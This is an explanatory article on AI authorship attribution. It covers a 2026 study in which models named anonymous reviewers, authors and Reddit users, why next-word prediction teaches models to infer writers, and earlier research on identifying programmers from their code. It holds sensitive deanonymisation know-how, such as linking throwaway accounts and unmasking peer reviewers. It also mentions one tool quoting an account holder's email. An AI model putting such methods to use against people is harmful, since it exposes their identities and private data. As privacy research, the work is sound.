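Newer models did not always do better in these informal trials. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* reported that Opus 4.8 left the right author out of its first twenty guesses for an article whose author Opus 4.7 had named at once. The same commenter had earlier seen Opus 4.8 succeed with 500 words of another piece. People who run these trials use their own prompts on one or two texts, and they have more reason to post a surprising success than a failure. Measuring how often models name the right author requires a fixed prompt, a large set of texts and a count of the misses.

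### One prompt, 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues tested this in the autumn of 2026 and published their results on December 1. Their prompt asks the model to judge which person wrote the attached text and to give its "best answer even when you are unsure". The model must first list its observations, each with a quotation from the text and a note of how strong the clue is, then weigh them and give a name and a confidence level. For Reddit comments, the prompt asks for a username.

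The model receives this prompt and one text, without web access, a list of candidates or any samples of known writing. The researchers ran these tests through APIs because, in an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written. Piper's worry about account information was therefore reasonable, although such information doesn't explain her results.

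Two of the six sets of texts were private:

- The larger set consists of 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had been a program co-chair of the conference. With approval from his university's ethics board, he ran all the tests on these reviews himself and did not show them to his co-authors.
- The smaller set consists of 398 reviews that four of the researchers and two doctoral students had written for 26 conferences and workshops between 2015 and 2026.

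The other four sets came from the public web, and everything in them appeared after September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5:

- 1,559 signed peer reviews from 47 journals, 90 of them from journals in the *Nature* family
- 120 new papers on language technology
- 206 short stories and novel excerpts by 187 authors, mostly from the websites of literary magazines
- 1,258 Reddit comments by 870 users in 32 forums, each comment at least 200 words long

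The researchers removed details that identified the writer. They cut the authors' names, the reference list, the acknowledgements and all web and email addresses from papers, and the reviewer's name and any statement of expertise from journal reviews. They also dropped Reddit comments in which users mentioned their own username or linked to a personal page. They kept the citations within the text, so a reviewer's recommendation of their own paper remained as a clue.

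For papers, an answer counted as correct if it named any one of the authors. For Reddit, the username had to be exact. For the ICML reviews, Daumé accepted small differences, such as an initial in place of a first name. With exact matching, the best model would have scored 50% instead of 55%.

### Who got named

This is the share of texts for which each model gave the right name, leaving out the few that it refused to answer:

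| Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% | 5% |
| Reviews by six volunteers | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 3% |
| Journal reviews | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% | 6% |
| Papers | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% | 8% |
| Stories | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% | 2% |
| Reddit comments | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

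Someone who picked names at random from the list of 3,342 ICML reviewers would be correct about once in 3,000 tries. The models had to come up with the name without a list.

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released less than two months after Opus 5.5, did best on every kind of text. The comparison between companies isn't quite fair, because Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek ran at high reasoning effort and the other three at medium, and more reasoning helps with some writers. Effort can't explain DeepSeek's scores, though. DeepSeek is the only one of the five models whose weights anyone can download, so for now the skill is mostly limited to three American companies and their customers. The researchers report spending roughly $2,700 on all the tests with human authors, or a few cents for each text and model. The web-browsing agent that Lermen and colleagues used cost $1 to $4 per person.

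AI-written reviews partly explain the low score on journal reviews. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 45% of the reviews that Pangram labelled human, 24% of the mixed ones, and 3.5% of the AI-written ones. For papers, the figures were 85%, 41% and 13%. A chatbot's prose presumably hides the habits of the person who asked for it, although reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may also be less well known. The ICML reviews date from two years before ChatGPT, so the reviewers wrote them themselves.

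How prominent the writer is also matters. Fable 5.2 named 78% of the reviewers for the *Nature* family, whose editors tend to invite prominent scientists. Opus 5.5 named 48 of the 84 that it answered, and Argon named 59 of 90. Prominence mattered even more for the stories. Fable 5.2 recognised every story by an author with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of those by authors without a profile there. Mills was right that most people who publish a story in a small magazine are still safe from being identified by a model that has only the story. But the ICML figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model just guesses the most famous name in a niche. The average reviewer wrote between four and five of the 15,136 reviews, so a handful of famous people could account for only a small fraction of them.

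On Reddit, accuracy depended heavily on the forum. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 79% of comments in r/cpp, a C++ programming forum, and 50% in r/ProgrammingLanguages, but only 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suspect that AI companies train on more text from programming forums because it makes their models better at coding. The overall figure of 31% is also slightly inflated, because the most active users are the easiest to name and contributed the most comments. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the users at least once. The comments were also long for Reddit, where many people write a sentence or two.

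Naming these users did them no harm, since anyone could already see their usernames above the comments. The danger is to someone who posts under a familiar username in one place and from a throwaway account in another. The test suggests that a model could often link the two accounts, although nobody in this sample was hiding, and people may write differently when they are.

### Why memorised text can't explain it

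Language models can recite some passages that appeared often in their training data. If a review appeared there next to the reviewer's name, a model could repeat the name without inferring anything from the writing. Chivers's book has this problem, and so does any test on old public text.

The ICML reviews were never published, so a model should not have seen them in training. The risk is nearly as low for the volunteers' reviews, since only 19 of the 398 texts were online, and those had no names attached.

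The public texts support the same conclusion, most clearly for Opus 5.5. They all appeared after its release, so it can't have trained on them, yet it named an author for 35% of the papers and the username behind 17% of the Reddit comments.

The case against memorisation is slightly weaker for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting data. Anthropic gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2026, but companies keep adjusting a model after the main stage of training, which can introduce newer text. However, Fable 5.2 scored higher on the private reviews than on public stories and Reddit comments, and memorisation would produce the opposite pattern.

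The models learned about these writers in training, from their other writing. They may therefore still recognise a writer from a text that expresses an opinion the writer has never published or covers a subject they have never posted about.

### Length and self-citation

Longer texts should be easier to attribute because they contain more clues. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, so a 125-word passage by him usually wouldn't contain it. Counts of common words are of little use at that length, so a model has to rely on whatever is distinctive in the passage.

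The volunteers' reviews include 132 meta-reviews, much shorter texts in which a senior organiser sums up several reviews and recommends a decision. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 31% of the meta-reviews and 68% of the ordinary reviews, and Opus 5.5 named the writer of 21% and 51%. Length is probably only part of the reason for the gap, since a meta-review mostly reports what other people thought. All the meta-reviews also came from two people.

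McArdle's experience suggests that the kind of text can matter more than its length. To name the writer, the model needed only about a tenth as many words from the eulogy as from either novel. A short text in which a writer argues or reminisces, as they do in their published work, may reveal more about who wrote it than a whole chapter of dialogue.

The clearest clue is a reviewer's citation of their own work. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of reviews with a self-citation and 17% of those without one. The other strong models showed a similar gap, with 76% and 11% for Opus 5.5, 76% and 13% for Argon, and 60% and 10% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But only about 85 of the roughly 330 reviewers Fable 5.2 identified came from the 106 reviews with a self-citation, and the other three quarters came from reviews without one. If a journal asked its reviewers to stop recommending their own papers, it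 would remove the clearest clue, but most of these reviewers could still be identified.

### Style or subject?

In a narrow field, a reader may be able to make a good guess at who wrote a text from its topic, without considering its style. A specialist can often name the two or three groups working on an obscure problem. When Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a paper's topic, they told it that they were asking who works on the problem, not who wrote the paper.

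The test used only 34 papers, and the model got 4 right from keywords (12%), 18 from the title and abstract (53%) and 26 from the full text (76%). Knowing who works on what was enough for most of the correct answers, and the full text added eight.

The outcome for reviews was completely different. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 the title and abstract of the paper under review and asked who had reviewed it. The model named the right reviewer for 2% of 789 journal reviews, compared with 28% when it read the review itself. Any paper has dozens of possible reviewers, and the editor's choice among them looks almost arbitrary to an outsider. Nearly all the information that identifies a reviewer is therefore in the review.

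That information can be something other than style in Mosteller and Wallace's sense. A review also shows what its writer considers a serious flaw, which older studies they think the authors have missed, and which side they take in a dispute. A reviewer could reword every sentence and still ask for the same experiment. Buterin's "intellectual habits" were clues of this kind.

The models' explanations are of limited help in separating the two. Piper found some of them absurd. Claude's explanation for naming her as the film reviewer was partly that effective altruists, members of a charitable movement to which she has ties, famously love the film, but she doubts that they do. ChatGPT's explanation was that her application essay was plainly written by someone who would go on to explain complex policy. Desai and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon, with access to Google Search, to check 5,477 factual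 claims about the outside world that four of the models had made while explaining their guesses about ICML reviewers. It found support for 95% of them. So the facts that newer models cite are mostly true, but a model may still have produced the justification after making its guess.

Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a *New Yorker* story, "Lost Child", to Joyce Carol Oates. Its explanation cited sentence fragments with no subject, sentences that begin with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks, and gave the pairing of this syntax with the subject matter as the deciding factor. The explanation at least describes the problem well, since plenty of writers use fragments or write about frightened children.

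Rewording a text while keeping its meaning tests more directly whether the model relies on wording or subject. When the researchers had Argon reword the texts, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on the volunteers' reviews but only from 35% to 31% on papers. This fits the topic experiments, since a paper's subject narrows the candidates to a few people however the paper is worded, while identifying a reviewer depends more on wording.

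## How do models acquire this ability without being trained for it?

No AI company has announced that it trained a model to name reviewers or Reddit users. The usual explanation is that the skill is a by-product of learning to predict text. According to *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the best clue to which word comes next is who is writing, so a model that learns to predict words well must also learn to infer things about the writer. The post acknowledges that most of the evidence at the time was anecdotal.

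### Why prediction rewards knowing the writer

Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison used it about once in six thousand. Suppose a program is predicting the words of an unsigned Federalist paper and considers the two equally likely to be the author. If it ignores the rest of each sentence, it should give "upon" a probability halfway between the two rates, about 1.6 in a thousand. When an "upon" appears, which is 18 times as likely from Hamilton as from Madison, the program should become about 95% sure of Hamilton and raise the probability of another "upon" to about 2.9 in a thousand. If Hamilton is the author, this improves its predictions.

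The same reasoning works for any number of possible authors:

P(next word) = sum over all authors of P(author, given the text so far) × P(next word, given that author and the text so far)

A model that behaves as if it were computing this sum predicts text better than one that treats all writers alike, so training favours it. But the formula describes an ideal predictor, and a real model might get most of the benefit from a cruder method.

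Experiments support some parts of the argument. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether knowing the author improves prediction. The researchers trained a separate model on the works of each of eight authors, then measured how well each model predicted text that was not in any model's training data. The model trained on the true author's work always predicted best. Models trained on only function words or only content words still picked up some of the differences between authors, but models trained on only the sequence of parts of speech mostly did not.

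Ordinary models also appear to infer what kind of person is writing. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 study, gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles and asked about the writer. The model identified the writer's gender correctly 86% of the time, compared with a baseline of about half from guessing by the overall proportions. It also did well on education and ethnicity. It did little better than the baseline on age, and worse than always guessing "straight" on sexual orientation.

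The same study describes two pieces of research on models' internal activity. In one, small networks learned to predict the output of simple artificial machines, and their internal activity came to track which state the machine was in. In the other, researchers trained simple programs called probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chat model's internal activity. With 19 real users, the probes' average accuracy rose from about 55% to 80% as the conversation went on. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since each new sentence is more evidence about the writer.

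How models get from recognizing kinds of people to recognizing particular people is conjecture. Knowing that a writer is a British economist helps a lot with predicting the next word, but knowing which British economist adds much less, and only if the model has seen enough of that person's writing to learn from it. The model also has to connect the style to a name. Web pages provide plenty of practice, because they show usernames beside comments and signatures below letters. When the name comes after the text, predicting it is authorship attribution, so ordinary training probably includes some of this task. How much of the skill comes from such pages is unknown, because companies keep their training data secret.

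### The first reports

The early reports came from people using base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots. In one anecdote, the base version of GPT-4 repeatedly identified Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, as the author of a draft he had written. The pseudonymous researcher janus wasn't sure any record of the incident survived, and ran a test that others with access to the model could repeat.

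The test used two comments on the same forum post, one by the pseudonymous essayist gwern and the other by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes. janus prompted the model with the text of each comment followed by "comment by" and looked at the probability of each possible next token. For gwern's comment, the various spellings of "gwern" added up to about 92%. For Barnes's comment, "Beth" came fourth with 6%, behind "adam", "ev" and "Daniel". But the model gave "Beth" about 1,100 times as much probability after Barnes's comment as after gwern's, so her comment contained considerable evidence of her identity that the model could use.

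This is useful evidence because a base model has learned only to predict text, so the skill can't have come from the later chatbot training. The test is easy, though, because Gwern had posted more than 11,000 comments on the forum and few people write in such detail about language models.

A weaker base model, davinci-002, gave "gwern" a probability of about 1% on the same prompt. According to janus, the two models' training data ended on the same date, so more recent text can't explain the difference. Janus thought faint signals like the one for Barnes would become reliable as models grew, and predicted that GPT-5 would be able to name her.

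Academic tests of smaller open models found the ability limited to famous writers. Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked three models to name the author of 400-word passages from the ten most popular books on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books. They reported false attribution as an important limitation. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, used single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels by 27 authors, published between 1839 and 1937. Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, named the correct author for 33% of the sentences. It was right for 88% of those by Charles Dickens and 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a Victorian bestseller whom few people read now.

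Hicke and Mimno point out that a model can get such an answer right only if it has memorised the passage along with its author, or if it has something like a profile of the author's style and matches the passage to it. They assumed that a model as small as Llama-3 8B was unlikely to have profiles of all these novelists and concluded that it had memorised many of the texts. Memorisation and style matching are hard to tell apart when the novels are old and famous.

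After further training on about a thousand sentences by each author, the model's accuracy on Corelli rose from 1.3% to 62%. Its accuracy on Dickens fell to 44%, perhaps because the new training overwrote some of what it had memorised. On sentences from novels left out of this further training, it scored about six and a half times as well as random guessing. So even a small model can learn a style from a modest amount of text if it is trained specifically on the task.

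### The more a person has written

In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the texts were new or private, which makes memorised passages an unlikely explanation. If the models rely on something like a profile instead, they should do best on people who have written a lot in places that AI companies train on. The researchers checked this for Reddit by counting how many posts and comments each user had made in the same forum over a year:

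| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

For fiction, they counted the ratings that readers had given an author's books on Goodreads. Fable 5.2 named authors with more ratings more often. It rarely named authors without a profile. It identified the author of 18% of stories by authors with fewer than 100 ratings, 24% for 100 to 999 ratings, and 50% for 1,000 to 10,000. It always named authors with more than 10,000 ratings, but that group had only 34 stories.

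Goodreads ratings measure how many people have read an author rather than how much the author has written. A popular novelist's style also reaches the training data through reviews, quotations and imitations by fans. The Reddit count is a closer measure of how much writing a model could have learned from, but it covers only one forum and one year.

Desai and colleagues also asked each model directly how well it knew a person. They gave it only a name or username, asked twice for a familiarity rating from 0 to 3, and averaged the two ratings. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and was right about 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3.

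On Reddit, the researchers used the AUC, or area under the curve, to compare how well the rating and posting activity predicted which accounts the model identified. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen account the model identified has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it failed to identify, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Opus 5.5's familiarity rating had an AUC of 0.89, and posting activity had 0.78. Even among accounts that were about equally active, Opus 5.5 identified between 17% and 56% of those it rated familiar and at most 14% of the rest.

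The rating probably predicts success better than the activity count because it depends on what the model retained from training, while the count is only a guess at what the training data contained. One model's ratings also predict another's success, presumably because the companies train on much of the same web. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 56% of the stories whose authors Gemini 4 Argon rated as known and 0.7% of the others.

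But a model can have stored information about people it rates as unfamiliar. Argon named the right user for 126 Reddit comments, 70 of them by people it had rated that way. Claude likewise named Patrick Stevens after saying it didn't know who he was.

All of this evidence is correlational. A novelist may be famous because of a distinctive style, and someone who posts 500 times a year in one forum may have stronger writing habits than an occasional visitor, so these people might be easier to recognise regardless of what was in the training data. The effect is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but the data can't rule out that it explains part.

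### Thinking for longer

Recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much of this they do. Desai and colleagues took 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts and ran three models at different settings, grouping the accounts by each model's own familiarity rating. The table gives accuracy at the lowest and highest setting:

| Model's familiarity with the account | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
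|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% → 8% | 0% → 0.5% | 5% → 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% → 38% | 11% → 34% | 28% → 40% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% → 85% | 61% → 76% | 57% → 64% |
| Very familiar | 88% → 89% | 76% → 88% | 71% → 82% |

The models had no web access, so when extra steps corrected a wrong answer, the information they used was already in the weights or the comment. When a model has learned only a little about someone, its weights apparently hold enough to identify them, but a quick answer often fails to produce the name. With more steps, the model can propose several candidates and check each against the text. The list of ICML reviewers may have helped Fable 5.2 for the same reason, since it supplied names but no writing samples. Desai and colleagues compare the pattern to factual questions, where longer reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than common ones.

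Fable 5.2 improved very little on very familiar accounts because its accuracy was already near 90% at the lowest setting. Opus 5.5 and Argon still gained 11 or 12 points on them. Fable 5.2 improved most on a group with only 19 accounts that had valid answers at both settings, where its accuracy rose from 8% to 44%. Most of the gain came at the highest setting, so tests at ordinary settings underestimate what the model can do with lesser-known people.

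### Writing as someone else

If a model stores a link between a name and a way of writing, it might also be able to imitate the writing when given the name. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, each with the name of a forum, and asked it to write two comments in each user's style without seeing any examples of the user's writing. Then they gave each imitation to Opus 5.5 as an unsigned text and asked who had written it.

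| Accounts | Number | Imitations traced to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rated familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Rated familiar, but not identified | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Identified, but not rated familiar | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

An account counts as traced if the model named the target from at least one of the two imitations. Opus 5.5 rated 219 accounts familiar but couldn't identify them, which suggests that a model can learn a username without learning how its owner writes. For the 166 accounts in the top row, the username alone was often enough to produce text that led back to the same person. This is the best evidence so far that the weights contain something like a profile.

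A weakness of the test is that the same model wrote and judged the imitations. Opus 5.5 might associate a user with a favorite subject, write about that subject, and then name the user because of it, so a poor imitation could still pass. A different company's model would be a better judge, as would people who know the user from the forum.

### Topic and community

A profile in this sense needn't be mainly about style. Knowing who works on what explains many of the correct answers for papers, but very few for journal reviews. Desai and colleagues didn't run a topic-only test on Reddit, so their results there could depend heavily on subjects and opinions. For example, a model could easily identify, without considering prose style, someone who brings up the same compiler bug in every thread.

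Mills raised another possibility, that a model recognises a community and names its best-known member. Janus's test offers slight evidence of this. The names that came ahead of "Beth" seem to belong to other people who write about AI safety, so GPT-4 had apparently identified the group without clearly identifying the person.

This can't be all that the newest models do. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 correctly named about 225 of the 860 users at least once. They came from 32 forums, so the model identified about seven people per forum on average. Naming the most prominent member each time would have identified about one. More likely, a model first narrows the field to a community, and can then name the person only if it has learned enough about them. That would explain both its successes and the way it fails.

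### Is the context window responsible?

When a model names a writer from a single text, everything it uses besides that text comes from its weights. Larger context windows don't explain this ability, because the texts take up little of them. The 125 words that Piper pasted into Claude are about 170 tokens, and the comment by gwern was about 300 words, or 400 tokens. The longest story in Desai and colleagues' collection has 20,947 words, or about 28,000 tokens, which is less than 3% of a million-token window.

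The size of a model's context window matters a great deal for matching a text against samples, because it limits how many candidates the model can compare at once. *AIDBench* (2024), an early test of language models on this task, added a search step to pick out likely candidates when the texts were too long for the window. A longer window can also hold more of the anonymous text, and longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of the 29 stories under 500 words and 43% of the 30 stories over 4,000 words. But 4,000 words is only about 5,300 tokens, far less than today's windows can hold. Reasoning also takes up room in the window, so a very small one would limit how long a model could reason.

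It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from training and how much from reasoning. In the effort experiment, Fable 5.2 at its lowest setting got 68% of comments right from accounts it had at least some familiarity with, and Opus 5.5 at its highest setting got 69%. Each model rated its own familiarity, so the two groups of accounts aren't identical, but Fable 5.2's newer weights seem to help about as much as all of Opus 5.5's extra reasoning. Those weights could be better because Anthropic used more text, a bigger model or a better training method. Janus's comparison of GPT-4 with davinci-002 doesn't isolate the cause either. It rules out a later cutoff date as the explanation, but the models may have differed in both size and amount of training data.

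An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would collect a large amount of writing from each of a few hundred people who have never published anything, then randomly choose whether none, ten, a hundred or a thousand of each person's texts went into the training data under that person's name. They would train several models of different sizes on otherwise identical data and ask each one who wrote new texts on unrelated subjects. Random assignment would break the link between how much someone has written and how famous or distinctive they are, so if accuracy rose with the number of texts, exposure would be the cause.

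Researchers could then test each trained model with short and long context windows, and with low and high reasoning effort. I expect window length to make almost no difference when the prompt contains only one text. Adding samples by the candidates would show how much a long window helps the model match the text to its author.

Hicke and Mimno took a small step in this direction by training Llama-3 further, but their training gave each novelist far more weight than any blogger gets in ordinary training. Only the AI companies could run the full version on models as large as Fable 5.2.

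## How accurately can programmers be identified from their code?

Desai and colleagues did not test any programs, and even the comments they took from a C++ forum were in English. Research on identifying programmers from their code predates chatbots, and nearly all of it involves matching anonymous code to samples from known programmers.

A programming language gives its users less freedom than English does, because a program that breaks the language's rules won't run. *Large-Scale and Language-Oblivious Code Authorship Identification* (Abuhamad, AbuHmed and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the basic difficulty of identifying programmers from their code. Still, almost any program can be written correctly in many ways, and programmers develop their own habits.

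### Layout, names and structure

These two C++ functions both take a list of numbers and a limit, and count how many numbers are above the limit.

```cpp
int countAbove(const vector<int>& values, int limit) {
    int count = 0;
    for (int value : values) {
        if (value > limit) {
            count++;
        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

```cpp
int cnt(vector<int> a, int k)
{
  int i=0, r=0;
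  while(i<a.size())
  {
    r += a[i]>k ? 1 : 0;
    i++;
  }
  return r;
}
```

Unlike the first programmer, the second puts each opening brace on its own line, indents by two spaces instead of four, and leaves out most of the spaces around symbols. The names in the first function are whole words, while those in the second are mostly single letters. One programmer organized the work as a "for" loop with an "if" inside it, and the other used a "while" loop and a compact expression that adds either 1 or 0.

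Differences of this last kind show up in the abstract syntax tree, the form into which a compiler parses a program before translating it. Each node of the tree is one construct of the language, such as a loop, a comparison or an assignment, and the nodes below it are its parts. Princeton CITP's *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015) compares it to the diagram of a sentence's grammar. Here are the loops of the two functions as simplified trees, with indentation showing what belongs to what:

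```
for each value                 while
    if                             i < size of a
        value > limit              add to r
        add 1 to count                 choose 1 or 0

a[i] > k
                                   add 1 to i
```

Syntax trees leave out spacing and braces. A formatting tool could give both functions the same layout, and renaming the variables would change only the labels at the ends of the branches, so the trees would still have different shapes. Syntax trees also show larger habits, such as nesting loops deeply or writing very long functions, which are hard to detect by counting words.

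### From 1,600 contestants to one name

The study that made syntax trees central to the field was by Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*. They used solutions from Google Code Jam, an annual contest in which thousands of people solved the same programming problems. Their main test worked like this:

1. They took nine C++ files by each of 250 contestants. All 250 had solved the same nine problems, and the files averaged about 70 lines.
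2. A parser that tolerates incomplete code turned every function into a syntax tree.
3. A program measured about 120,000 features. Some described layout, such as the proportion of white space. Others counted words in the code, or recorded how deep the trees went and how often one kind of node sat directly below another.
4. The researchers threw away every feature that, taken alone, carried no information about the author. This left 928, of which 44% came from syntax trees and 1% from layout. The rest were mostly counts of words and symbols.
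5. They trained a random forest, a collection of 300 decision trees. Each decision tree asks a series of questions about a file's features and votes for an author, and the author with the most votes wins.
6. They trained the forest on eight files from each person and tested it on the ninth, which solved a problem that was not in the training files. They repeated this until every file had served as the test.

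Step 4 uses a quantity called information gain:

information gain = H(author) − H(author, once the feature is known)

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. With 250 equally likely authors, it is log₂(250), or about 8 bits. If half of them always put the opening brace on its own line and the other half never do, the brace's position cuts the list to 125 and removes one bit. No yes-or-no habit can remove more than one bit on average, so identifying one person out of 250 takes at least eight such habits, and one out of 1,600 takes at least eleven. Real habits overlap and people are inconsistent, so in practice it takes many more.

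The random forest identified the right contestant for 95% of the files. With the same features, it scored 97% on 250 contestants from 2012, so the features also worked beyond the original group. With 1,600 contestants, accuracy was 92.83% (94% in the paper's abstract), compared with 0.06% for random guessing.

Features from the code's syntax trees contributed most to accuracy. In a group of 62 contestants, the random forest was 98% accurate with all features, 96% with only the syntactic ones, and 89% without them. Programmers' styles also remained recognizable over time. The researchers trained the forest on files that 25 people wrote in 2012 and tested it on one file that each person wrote in 2014. It identified 24 of the 25 correctly.

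Better programmers were easier to identify. The researchers compared two groups of 62 contestants on the same seven easy problems. Accuracy was 96% for those who went on to solve fourteen problems and 91% for those who stopped at seven. For the stronger group, accuracy was 99% on their seven harder problems, perhaps because a harder problem gives a programmer more choices to make.

The method was less accurate in Python, at 54% for 229 people, though the researchers used only syntactic features and a less forgiving parser in that test. Abuhamad and colleagues later reached 96% accuracy for 3,458 Python contestants by having a neural network learn which features to use. The network's input was counts of words and word pairs, weighted to favor terms that are frequent in one file but rare in the others. Because this doesn't require knowledge of a language's grammar, the same system works for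 C, C++, Java and Python, and for people who write in two of them.

Given seven files from each person, a neural network named the right author among 8,903 C++ programming contestants 92.3% of the time. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had reached about the same accuracy with nine files each and a pool less than a fifth as large. *Language and Obfuscation Oblivious Source Code Authorship Attribution* probably has the largest pool of contestants so far, at 20,458, and the different neural network it tested scored 85%.

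### Compiled programs

Many programmers distribute only the compiled version of their software, a file of instructions for the processor. Compiling discards comments, layout and usually variable names, and it can rearrange the program to make it faster. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015, revised 2018) found that compiling removes much less of the programmer's style than one would expect.

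The researchers ran compiled contest programs through disassemblers, which list the processor's instructions in readable form, and a decompiler, which reconstructs rough source code from which they could again build syntax trees. They kept 53 of about 705,000 features. A random forest trained on eight programs by each contestant identified 96% of programs correctly with 100 candidates and 83% with 600. With only one known program per person, it identified 65% correctly with 100 candidates.

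Reconstructed code doesn't look much like the original. Their measured features had an average similarity of 0.35, where 1 means identical. But when the researchers trained a program to predict the original features from the reconstructed ones, its predictions had a similarity of 0.81 to the originals. The compiler apparently changes the traces of a person's habits in a regular way, so a program trained on enough examples can still recognize them.

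Setting the compiler to its highest optimization level reduced accuracy from 96% to 89%. Removing the names that remain in a compiled file reduced accuracy more, by about a quarter. All of these results assume that the analyst knows which compiler and settings the programmer used and can compile the known samples in the same way. According to the researchers, existing tools can usually identify the compiler and settings from the file.

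The random forest always picks one of the candidates, so the researchers also tested it on 900 programs by 100 people outside the candidate pool. It attributed every program to someone in the pool, but its average confidence was 0.40, compared with 0.49 for its mistakes about people who were in the pool. When the researchers rejected every answer with confidence below 0.72, they got the right outcome for 90% of 1,800 programs, half of which were by outsiders.

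They then tried the method on 50 programmers from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, choosing projects with only one contributor. Accuracy fell to 65%, even though the main experiment had twice as many programmers.

### Why contest code flatters the methods

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used code from a contest because everyone in it solves the same problems, so the subject of a file doesn't help identify its author. In an ordinary project, Alice might write the networking code while Bob writes the user interface. A program trained on their files might learn to tell networking from interfaces, and could then identify the author of a file without having learned either person's style. The forest's score rose from 95% to 98% when the researchers gave it code by contestants who had solved different problems, which suggests that subject matter helps.

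In other ways, a contest is close to ideal for the analyst. One person writes each file, under time pressure, with no colleagues to edit it and no house style. Everyone in the pool has supplied the same number of files. Each contestant also tends to paste the same opening lines into every solution. Abuhamad and colleagues plotted 30 leading terms for five contestants. One of the terms was "define pb", an abbreviation that competitive programmers use to save typing. It is a strong clue in a contest, but the same person might never use it at work.

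Most professional code has several authors, and a contributor to a shared file may have written only a few lines of it. Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017), in *Git Blame Who?*, tested whether such fragments are enough to identify a programmer. They collected C++ projects from GitHub and ran git blame, a command that lists who last changed each line of a file. They treated consecutive lines attributed to the same person as one fragment. In a sample of the data, 54% of the fragments were a single line.

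With 106 candidates and at least 150 fragments from each, a random forest attributed about 73% of individual fragments correctly. This seems too high for style alone, since one line of code offers few choices. The features included the words in the code, so the forest may have relied more on project-specific names than on programmers' habits. A later paper by the same group reported 48.8% for 104 programmers, according to *Stylometry for real-world expert coders* (2024).

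Fragments are much easier to attribute in groups. On GitHub, all contributions from one account are linked, even if the account is anonymous. Dauber and colleagues had the forest estimate how likely each candidate was to have written each fragment, then averaged the estimates over all the fragments from one account. If the true author gets 30% on nearly every fragment while the other 70% goes to different people each time, the true author soon has by far the highest average. Accuracy for the 106 programmers passed 95% with two fragments and reached 99% with fifteen. Even a weak program that got 38% of single fragments right exceeded 90% with groups of ten.

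Some results on real projects are as high as those from contests. Abuhamad and colleagues correctly attributed files to 745 C programmers on GitHub 94% of the time. Their GitHub code came from 1,987 repositories (projects stored with their history of changes), only about two for each programmer tested. Many test files therefore probably came from the same projects as training files and shared their function names, libraries and subject. In that case, a high score doesn't show that the system would recognize the programmer in a new project.

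A model that recognizes the project rather than the programmer would be useless for some proposed uses of attribution. Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020), in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, suggest that a software team could use attribution to find a co-author missing from the project's history. Everyone on the team works on the same project, so only the person's own way of coding can distinguish them. A fair test of whether a model can recognize a person's way of coding would train it on one of their projects and test it on another.

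*Stylometry for real-world expert coders* comes closer to the conditions that an open-source contributor faces. Its data came from popular Python packages and their contributors' other projects. The researchers kept 104 programmers with 1,100 functions each, drawn from many projects. They replaced every comment with the same placeholder, so that a neural network could use the presence of a comment but not its content. Half the test functions had fewer than about 300 characters, or perhaps ten short lines.

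The best network named the right author of 44.8% of the functions, compared with 1% for random guessing. The researchers also tested a network on functions by 104 other people whose code it had not been trained on. The most similar function in the collection was by the same person in 36.9% of cases. With only five people to choose from, this rose to 71%, compared with 20% for guessing. The most similar function could still be from the same project, so part of the success may be due to subject matter here too.

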